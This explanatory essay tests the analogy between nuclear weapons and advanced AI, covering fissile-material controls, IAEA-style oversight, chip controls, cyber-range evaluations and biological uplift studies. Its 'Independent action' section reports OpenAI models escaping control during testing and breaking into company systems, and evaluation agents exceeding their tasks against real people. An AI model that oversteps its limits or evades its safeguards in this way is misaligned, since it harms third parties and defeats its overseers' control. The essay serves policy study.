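# Nuclear weapons and advanced AI: where the comparison holds and where it fails

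## What is being compared, and what the comparison is used for

Nuclear weapons are explosives that take their energy from the nuclei of atoms. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities that August. Nobody has used one in war since. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to computer systems that learn from data and can write, program and reason at roughly the level of skilled people, and to the stronger systems that their developers expect to build next. Scientists, company heads and officials often compare the two, and conclude from the comparison that governments should control the most powerful AI, that exports need limits, that rival states will deter each other, and that an international body should carry out inspections.

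"Nuclear" can refer to a field of physics, an electricity industry, a class of weapon, a military doctrine or a body of treaties, and a person who compares AI with nuclear technology usually has only one of these in mind.

### Fission, reactors and bombs

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, the nucleus can split in two, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. Chemists in Berlin discovered this process, called fission, in 1938. If enough of the new neutrons split further nuclei, the chain reaction sustains itself. A bomb needs a very fast chain reaction, which in practice requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile material. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that splits readily, so an enrichment plant has to raise the share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a reprocessing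 plant separates it chemically from the spent fuel.

A reactor keeps the chain reaction steady, with each fission causing one more on average, and uses the heat to make electricity. A bomb forces fissile material together so quickly that the fissions multiply, releasing the energy in about a millionth of a second. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between three and five per cent, which cannot explode as a bomb does, whereas weapon designers want uranium enriched to about ninety per cent.

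In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) see "hard lines between peaceful and military use" in that gap, and no such line in AI. They overstate how clear the line is for nuclear technology. They write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, yet France reprocesses fuel from its power stations and makes new fuel out of the plutonium. Centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb material if the operator keeps running the uranium through them. A line does exist, but it depends on how far a state enriches uranium and what it does with its plutonium, which someone has to check on site.

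Deterrence means preventing an act by credibly threatening consequences; nuclear-armed states threaten to answer a nuclear attack in kind. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All parties may use nuclear energy peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that material is not diverted to weapons.

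### Training, weights and chips

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its response to an input, such as a question, depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights, which are set by training. The developer runs examples through the model, and an algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

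Training or running a model takes compute, the processing done by chips. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, and running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training it did.

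Most frontier developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can refuse a request or cut off a user. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall them afterwards. Users can also fine-tune such a model, which means retraining it a little on their own data, and Klyman and Piliero point out that this removes common safeguards easily and cheaply.

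Arguments about the future of AI often use two more terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to AI with human-level ability in all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence to AI well beyond that level.

### Who makes the comparison, and what they want from it

The best-known instance of the comparison is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which leading AI scientists and company heads said that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside "pandemics and nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign.

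That sentence compares only the size of the two dangers. A signatory could accept it while thinking that AI resembles a bomb in no other way. It shows that people who build these systems take the danger seriously, but it is weak evidence about how large the danger is, since it contains no probability or argument. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, went further in the accompanying text. He said that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI called for the same level of effort. That advice is useful only if states can cooperate over AI in a similar way, and the one-sentence statement gives no reason to think they can.

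Eight days earlier, Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had written in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects. The agency would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict deployment and levels of security. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could follow. Firms and open-source projects below the threshold would continue without licences or audits.

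The three thought the plan might work because inspectors could track compute and energy use, so it depends on dangerous projects being large enough to notice. But in the same post, when arguing that nobody could reliably stop superintelligence, they note that the cost of building it falls every year and the number of builders is growing quickly. If so, a fixed compute threshold will catch fewer dangerous projects over time.

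Altman was still proposing the idea in February 2026, when he told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI, as AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026) reported. He wanted it to be able to respond quickly, and his example of the danger was a capable open-source biology model that could help people create new pathogens. The IAEA is a poor fit for that example because its inspectors visit known sites and account for material, whereas a model that thousands of people have already downloaded isn't held at any particular site. By July he was also citing aviation safety rules and international financial standards alongside the IAEA. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) summary, he argued that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together, and that the IAEA did its work even while the United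 States and the Soviet Union were enlarging their arsenals.

Klyman and Piliero report that António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, has also proposed an IAEA equivalent for AI. Hassabis supported the idea for a time. DailyAI's *AGI by 2035?* (2025) described him as calling for an oversight body like the IAEA and a shared research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains that he based his detailed plan of July 2026 on FINRA instead, the private, industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under a federal agency's supervision. (Hassabis was then running Google DeepMind; he has since become its chair, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).) Developers would at first submit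 frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Later, every model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the American market, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. The plan relies on developers wanting access to American customers, and does not depend on any feature of nuclear technology. In the same month's debate, Amodei preferred an agency like the one that regulates American aviation.

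Others invoke the Manhattan Project, the US government's wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to reach AGI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) lists such a government-led effort, along with the IAEA and CERN, among the main policies adapted from nuclear history. Supporters of an IAEA for AI hope to restrain the technology, while supporters of a Manhattan Project hope to get it first, so the comparison by itself favours neither policy.

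### What researchers have done with it

Hatz, who works at Uppsala University, systematically reviewed the scholarly use of the comparison. She searched two large databases of journal articles, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace". For the web search, she added phrases like "lessons from" and "historical precedent". She read titles, abstracts and introductions, then followed up the reference lists of the works she had chosen. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalries. After excluding works that engaged too little with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendation for AI, or only proposed applying existing law to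 AI weapons, she had 43 works.

These rules would probably have excluded an author who concluded that nuclear history has nothing to offer AI policy and so recommended nothing. Hatz's review is therefore good evidence of how researchers use the comparison when they find it useful, but much weaker evidence of how often it is useful.

She sorts the works by the problem they address. Some examine the years between 1938 and 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible in theory but nobody had made one. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace, who studied the episode in 2015, judged his success limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord (2022) concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that a developer should not rely on secrecy to protect its lead and put off safety work until just before it reaches powerful AI, because the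 key ideas will leak and rivals will be close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) add that secrecy can itself damage deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. They also describe the period from 1944 to 1951 as a rare opportunity, when statesmen seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic energy, as in the Baruch Plan that the United States put to the United Nations.

A larger body of work deals with security between states. Hatz finds fairly wide agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, in which rivals build up weapons in response to each other. AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across most of the economy, as electricity is, so many authors speak instead of a technology race, in which rivals compete to reach a capability first, whether or not it is a weapon. This work also uses the idea of deterrence, in the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction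 (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt at AI dominance. It also applies nonproliferation, policy that aims to keep a weapon or technology from spreading, to advanced chips instead of fissile material. Ding (2024) examined American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety, and found that more complex safety technologies required more trust to transfer, because each side risked exposing its own secrets.

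The proposals for international institutions mostly concern the IAEA, and most writers who discuss it also dwell on its limits. Verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, is the recurring difficulty because software changes fast and is hard to observe.

The remaining works concern safety rules within one country, and Hatz calls this part of the literature quite optimistic. They draw mostly on nuclear power rather than weapons, often alongside aviation, medicines and finance. One idea they borrow is affirmative safety, which requires developers to show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below a set threshold. Another is nuclear liability law, which typically makes a plant's operator answerable for an accident, caps the amount owed, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Ortega (2025) wants AI companies to report accidents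 and near-misses, as reactor operators and airlines do, and to decide beforehand which events count. Such rules need an identifiable operator and a regulator with the expertise to check its work. They don't require a scarce material or agreement between hostile states, which may be why these works are the most hopeful.

Hatz's main finding is that much of the value of comparing AI with nuclear technology does not depend on close similarity, contrary to critics who say the two are too different for the comparison to be worth making. She argues that concepts from nuclear deterrence help writers say precisely where an AI standoff would differ. The comparison can also provide warnings, because it is useful to learn why a policy that succeeded for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Finally, nuclear history gives bold proposals a serious precedent. Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to support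 international control of atomic energy, so a scholar today can discuss an international monopoly over compute and still be taken seriously.

She is right that none of these uses requires the two technologies to be identical. But these are uses in thinking and debate, and they don't show whether any given policy would work. People who borrow a concept can also carry over its old assumptions without noticing. The respectable ancestry is even weaker support, because the early plans for international control failed, and their history shows only that serious people once proposed them.

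Hatz also reports cautions about method from the work she reviews. Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the nuclear age is a single case and that its surviving record may be biased. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and deterrence, treaties, moral revulsion and luck could each account for part of that. Nobody can rerun the period without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to learn what the treaty contributed. Hatz adds that early studies looked mainly at the 1940s and more recent ones at inspection and arms treaties. She worries that AI develops so fast that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers have finished studying the previous one.

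### Testing one inference at a time

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities between nuclear weapons and AI and ten differences, and they judge the differences more significant. The similarities include catastrophic risk, military use and great-power rivalry. The differences include AI's general-purpose nature, the leading role of private companies, frequent open release and sharply falling prices. The list is a useful inventory, but it can't support an overall verdict, because a difference that ruins one argument may be irrelevant to another. For example, falling prices matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to restrict AI by restricting its inputs, but they have little bearing on the claim that AI could do as much harm as a nuclear war.

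A stricter method is to name the conclusion, name the nuclear property it depends on, and ask whether AI has that property. If AI lacks it, the nuclear precedent doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be right for some other reason.

One argument from the comparison is that governments can keep dangerous AI from spreading by controlling chips, much as they have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material. The nuclear policy depends on every bomb needing its own supply of uranium or plutonium. A state with perfect blueprints can't build a bomb without that material, and owning one bomb doesn't help it produce the material for a second. Training a new frontier model also requires a great many advanced chips, and Klyman and Piliero put the American and Chinese share of the world's computing supply at more than two-thirds. But anyone who obtains a trained model's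 weights can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run the model. The nuclear precedent therefore lends some support to chip controls as a way to limit who can build a frontier model, but very little to using them to contain a model whose weights are already out.

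## What each technology does: destructive power, usefulness and independent action

Governments restrict uranium because of the damage a nuclear bomb can do. Whether AI should be restricted similarly depends on how much harm it could do, what people would lose under those restrictions, how much a state gains by having it, and whether its owner can control it.

### Scale of harm

The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Together with the Nagasaki bomb, it killed roughly 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945, depending on the estimate. Engineers can work out what a larger weapon would do. The distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the energy released. A one-megaton weapon is about 67 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so it wrecks buildings about four times as far away, over about sixteen times the area.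 The effects of a full nuclear war are harder to predict, because smoke from burning cities might cool the climate and ruin harvests, and scientists disagree about how badly.

AI has no such formula. Klyman and Piliero noted in 2024 that AI, unlike the bomb, had not yet caused mass deaths, and it still has not. Estimates of its worst effects rest on tests of what models can do and on arguments about what would happen if someone used those abilities to do harm. The tests are most advanced for hacking.

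The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. It also solved 73 per cent of a set of expert-level exercises that no model could do before April 2025. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to them.

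AISI also tracks the pace of progress. It rates each hacking task by the time a human expert would need, then estimates how long a task a model can complete four times out of five. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. The tasks are now too short to measure the newest models well. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

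Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their observation that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. That is evidence against Mythos Preview being uniquely dangerous, but the existence of a second model with similar abilities does not reduce the danger.

By December AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with protected internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automatic defences on each machine. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no route in planted by AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra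 solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

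The test was easier for the attacker than most real networks would be. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. No security staff were watching, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. But the models might do less damage to a real company, whose staff might notice an intrusion lasting fifteen hours and stop it.

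In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Attackers already use AI against governments. In late 2026 Canada, the European Commission and Britain's welfare and pensions department all reported AI-assisted attacks, according to ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026). Canada shut down its system for export permits and restored it within days. The Commission detected its attack on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November. The disruptions were serious,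 but everything that went offline could be restored. Canada has not said whether the attackers stole anything.

In biology the feared outcome is much worse because a pathogen spreads by itself, but the evidence is more limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a stand-in virus that is not known to cause disease. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the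 core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish, and so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, though both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But the trial was easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks.

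Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, think the models' mistakes explain more of the result than many readers assumed. Those readers took it as proof that hands-on skill, which nobody can learn from text, protects the world from amateur biologists. Rodriguez and his colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, a research institute, reread the participants' chats and notebooks for one task, assembling DNA. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right fragments of DNA, of whom only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used the right fragments with the right method. Twelve out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the success rate from the original count. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the old mistakes, so they expect that later trials could find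 a larger effect. That prediction is plausible but untested. The people who picked the right fragments may also have been more careful at the bench, in which case better advice would help the others less than the 41 per cent suggests.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The Australian researchers in *AI让生物武器更易研发*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, are more sceptical. They say AI does not yet let ordinary people make such weapons easily, because the work still takes expertise and tens of thousands of dollars' worth of equipment and materials. The report also mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which researchers outside the United States broke the company's rules with research that could support biological weapons.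 Anthropic closed their accounts. A trial with novices cannot measure how much AI helps people who already have laboratory experience.

If AI's worst cases are as bad as a nuclear war, even a small chance of them justifies expensive precautions, and governments cannot wait to learn from the first disaster. If they are much less severe, regulators should treat AI like other hazards they manage through liability and correction after accidents. The evidence from 2026 justifies testing every new frontier model for hacking and biological skills, but it does not establish that today's models could kill as many people as a nuclear weapon could.

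How people learned of the danger also matters for policy. Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which hostile governments all accepted as fact. AI rules have to rest on test results, which experts interpret differently and which quickly go out of date. Haigh advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

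Money spent on defence also buys more safety against AI hacking than it ever did against nuclear weapons. No city can make a direct nuclear hit tolerable, but a company will suffer less from a cyberattack, whoever built the AI model behind it, if it fixes flaws within hours, takes unnecessary systems off the internet and keeps tested backups. It can also use AI to find its own flaws before attackers do.

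### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

The guest essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) begins its case against the comparison by contrasting how useful the two technologies are. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important political use of splitting atoms is the bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the essay predicts that most of its uses will be commercial. Even in armed forces, it predicts that common uses will include decision-support tools, which are not weapons.

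ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, according to Klyman and Piliero. In biology, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, helped win its developers a Nobel Prize in 2024. Researchers have since used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria and might one day be used to treat infections.

A state that gives up nuclear weapons keeps its power stations and medical isotopes, but a state that gave up advanced AI would lose its help with drug research, programming and cyber defence, because the same model can do both these things and the dangerous ones. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps scientists find new medicines but could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. David Kainer, a computational biologist quoted in Lianhe Zaobao, says that malicious research and normal science often use similar methods of analysis,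 so strict safeguards may block useful work.

A restriction is worth having if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the benefits lost. Restricting nuclear weapons sacrifices almost no benefits outside the armed forces, but the same restriction on AI would sacrifice large ones, so it would take a greater danger to justify. The AI restriction is also less likely to last, because every government that complies gives up those benefits each year and can gain by cheating even if it has no wish to attack anyone.

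The loss depends on what a government restricts, though. A complete ban would sacrifice every benefit of AI. Delaying the next frontier model sacrifices only its improvement over existing models, and only until the delay ends. Making developers refuse requests for help with hacking sacrifices even less, although it will frustrate some honest security researchers. The AI Frontiers argument is strong against a general lockdown but much weaker against a delay or a safeguard.

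Its own recommendations support this. The essay recommends that existing institutions and standards bodies govern AI, and gives the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the International Civil Aviation Organization as examples. The FDA keeps a new medicine off the market until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe and effective, which shows that a regulator can demand proof before a product is sold even when millions of people need it.

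The essay also says that AI is "not a weapon at all", which is hard to defend without qualification after the December test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are general-purpose models, and they took over a protected network without OpenAI having to build a separate hacking system. Generality makes AI hard to restrict without losing useful applications, but it also means that a developer trying to build a better programming assistant may produce a model that is better at breaking into networks. A government that monitored only military projects would miss that development.

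The essay treats AI's help in building weapons of mass destruction as an uncertain risk and one factor among several. It notes that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build such weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. But a doctorate takes years and produces one person, who can refuse to take part, while a model can help thousands of people at once. Once the model's weights are public, people can also use it without any company screening their requests.

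### Strategic value

According to an essay in AI Frontiers, the strategic value of a nuclear weapon is binary. It depends on whether a state has one, and the essay holds that even the oldest and crudest bomb has huge consequences for international politics. As evidence, it cites the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 on Iran's nuclear sites, which followed years of concern that Iran might get a bomb. The essay groups AI with aircraft carriers, combustion engines and electricity, whose value is continuous and depends more on how well the technology performs than on whether a state has it.

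That contrast slightly oversimplifies the nuclear side. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of bombs, partly because each wanted enough to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Being close to a bomb evidently matters too, since Iran came under attack without having one. Still, the first few weapons make most of the difference. Once a state can certainly destroy an attacker's cities, another hundred warheads add little. Klyman and Piliero say AI is peculiar in that its advantages do not plateau in this way.

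When a technology's value jumps at a threshold, governments can aim their policy there. Inspectors know what to look for, and a state that stops just short of a bomb gets only a small part of the benefit. AI has no such threshold, and a rival half a year behind has most of what the leader has. AISI estimates that open releases trail the frontier by four to six months, so Haigh expects open-weight models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. Holding a rival back therefore delays it, and the value of the delay depends on how the leader uses the time.

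Yet gradual progress can produce sudden changes on a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. To a company with a similar network, that difference would look almost binary. It would not last as long as the difference a bomb makes, because the company can fix its network's flaws and other developers catch up. But a state with the better model could do a lot of damage in the meantime, and the essay's account of continuous value leaves that out.

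The essay allows one exception: superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage over everyone who came later, in which case AI would have a binary effect. The essay gives this possibility little weight because superintelligence is an ambiguous and unproven concept, and because AI already has strategic value without it. Neither reason shows that it won't happen. Superintelligence is also what Altman and his colleagues had in mind when they proposed an agency like the IAEA. The essay therefore doesn't refute their proposal, though its argument does work against nuclear-style rules for ordinary AI products.

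If superintelligence gave the first state to build it a permanent lead, the history of nuclear weapons would be an imperfect guide. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and got much of the protection that a bomb provides. Britain, France and China followed. A state that builds nuclear weapons late still gets most of the benefit. Rivals would have a much stronger reason to build superintelligence first, or to stop whoever was ahead, because building it second would be worth very little.

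### Independent action

A nuclear weapon has no goals, and it never chooses a target or looks for a way around its own locks. It can still go off by accident, and an officer who misreads a radar screen can order a launch. An AI agent, by contrast, is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and that chooses its own steps towards a task. People usually specify the task but not the steps, so an agent can take a step that they never intended and would have forbidden. This doesn't require malice or consciousness, because training rewards success and such a step is sometimes what succeeds.

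In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the company's control during internal testing and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026; Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

In a small number of runs of a hacking test, AISI's own agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened limits on the agents' internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It later ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

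Both incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards. They are weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday tasks such as booking a flight, and they do not show that any model has lasting aims of its own. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, bought the materials or released a pathogen by itself, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. But in both incidents, agents got past limits set by specialists in this danger at OpenAI and AISI.

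The developer of a new AI model is the first to face its risks, because it trains and tests the model before any customer or enemy can use it. The model runs on the developer's own computers, often with its safeguards off because testers want to find the limits of what it can do. If the model breaks out of a test, the nearest systems it could break into are the developer's.

Building the atomic bomb was also risky. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946. The radiation harmed only people in the room. Before the first nuclear test, physicists had also worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that it would not. AI developers cannot calculate what a new model will do, so they have to run it to find out.

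AI agents can act outside their instructions, so a government could be harmed by its own best model even if it kept that model away from every enemy. It also has reason to care about safety in its rivals' laboratories, because an agent that escapes in one country can attack computers in any other. If AI could not act independently, the main question would be who has it, as with nuclear weapons.

Klyman and Piliero see a precedent for AI in permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. They say the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, and they quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an equivalent for AI that each side would be glad for its competitors to use. The reasoning applies well to AI, but the engineering is harder. A permissive action link has to stop a thief or a disobedient officer,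 but the warhead does nothing to get around it. A lock on an AI agent also has to stop the agent itself, which may be better at finding software flaws than the people who wrote the lock.

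## What each technology is made from and how it spreads

Locks on a weapon or a model matter only once somebody has it. Governments have mostly tried to stop nuclear weapons earlier, by controlling the materials and machines needed to make them, and supporters of chip controls hope to do the same for AI.

### From ore to bomb

Uranium is present in almost all soil and rock, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). A mill turns mined ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a chemical plant purifies it. A state that wants a bomb then either enriches the uranium or uses it in a reactor to make plutonium, which it separates from the spent fuel. Either way, engineers then cast and machine the metal and assemble a weapon around it.

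Controlling uranium mines is a poor way to stop a weapons programme, because many countries have ore and power stations need it too. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, full inspection procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, although many states must also report on their mines.

Enrichment and reprocessing are much better places to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The two main isotopes of uranium are chemically almost identical, so separating them takes large numbers of precise machines, and the Union of Concerned Scientists calls this the main barrier to making bomb-grade uranium. Plutonium is easier to separate from uranium because it is a different element, but spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it remotely, behind heavy shielding. Other governments can block exports of the machinery, inspect the plants, or bomb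 them, as happened in Iran in June 2025.

Once a state has the material, outsiders have little time to react. The IAEA estimates that a state which has built and tested everything else needs seven to ten days to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components. The estimate is one to three months for spent fuel and three to twelve months for uranium enriched to below 20 per cent.

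The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and ten tonnes for natural uranium. For highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to at least 20 per cent, it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. About 28 kilograms of uranium metal enriched to 90 per cent contains that much.

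These figures are higher than the minimum a bomb needs because they allow for losses in manufacture, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has argued for cutting the agency's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current level, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Stricter figures would cost more to enforce. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium quantity would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

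Enrichment technology has spread despite controls, from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran. The world held about 550 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2024, nearly 69,000 significant quantities, so a thief could in principle skip most of the work. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists regards the shortage of usable fissile material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

### From chip to trained model

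An AI model depends first on a suitable chip design. Nvidia, an American company, has over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia has no factories. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and it relies on machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes those machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

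Three of the five companies that make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment are American, according to Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and spoke on the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. The other two are ASML and Tokyo Electron. Because every advanced chip involves American technology at some stage, the US government claims the right to control exports of these chips even when a foreign company designed and built them.

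The developer then needs thousands of chips in a data centre. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the company's leading chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Outsiders can usually spot a building that uses that much power, although its owner might hide it underground or inside another industrial site. They have more trouble finding out what the chips are doing, because most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

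A cloud company that rents out chips can refuse a training run if it knows who the customer is and what the job involves. Once training ends, only the developer's security protects the weights from theft, and if the weights leak, nobody can find every computer that runs a copy. Governments therefore have the most control at the chip factory and lose most of it after training.

### Chips as AI's fissile material

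Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for governing AI through compute, though they credit Tim Hwang as among the first to highlight the idea, in 2018. Large clusters are easy to detect, and regulators can count chips and measure their speed. A chip's owner can keep others from using it, and two people cannot use the same processing capacity at once, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are published. Very few companies can also make the chips.

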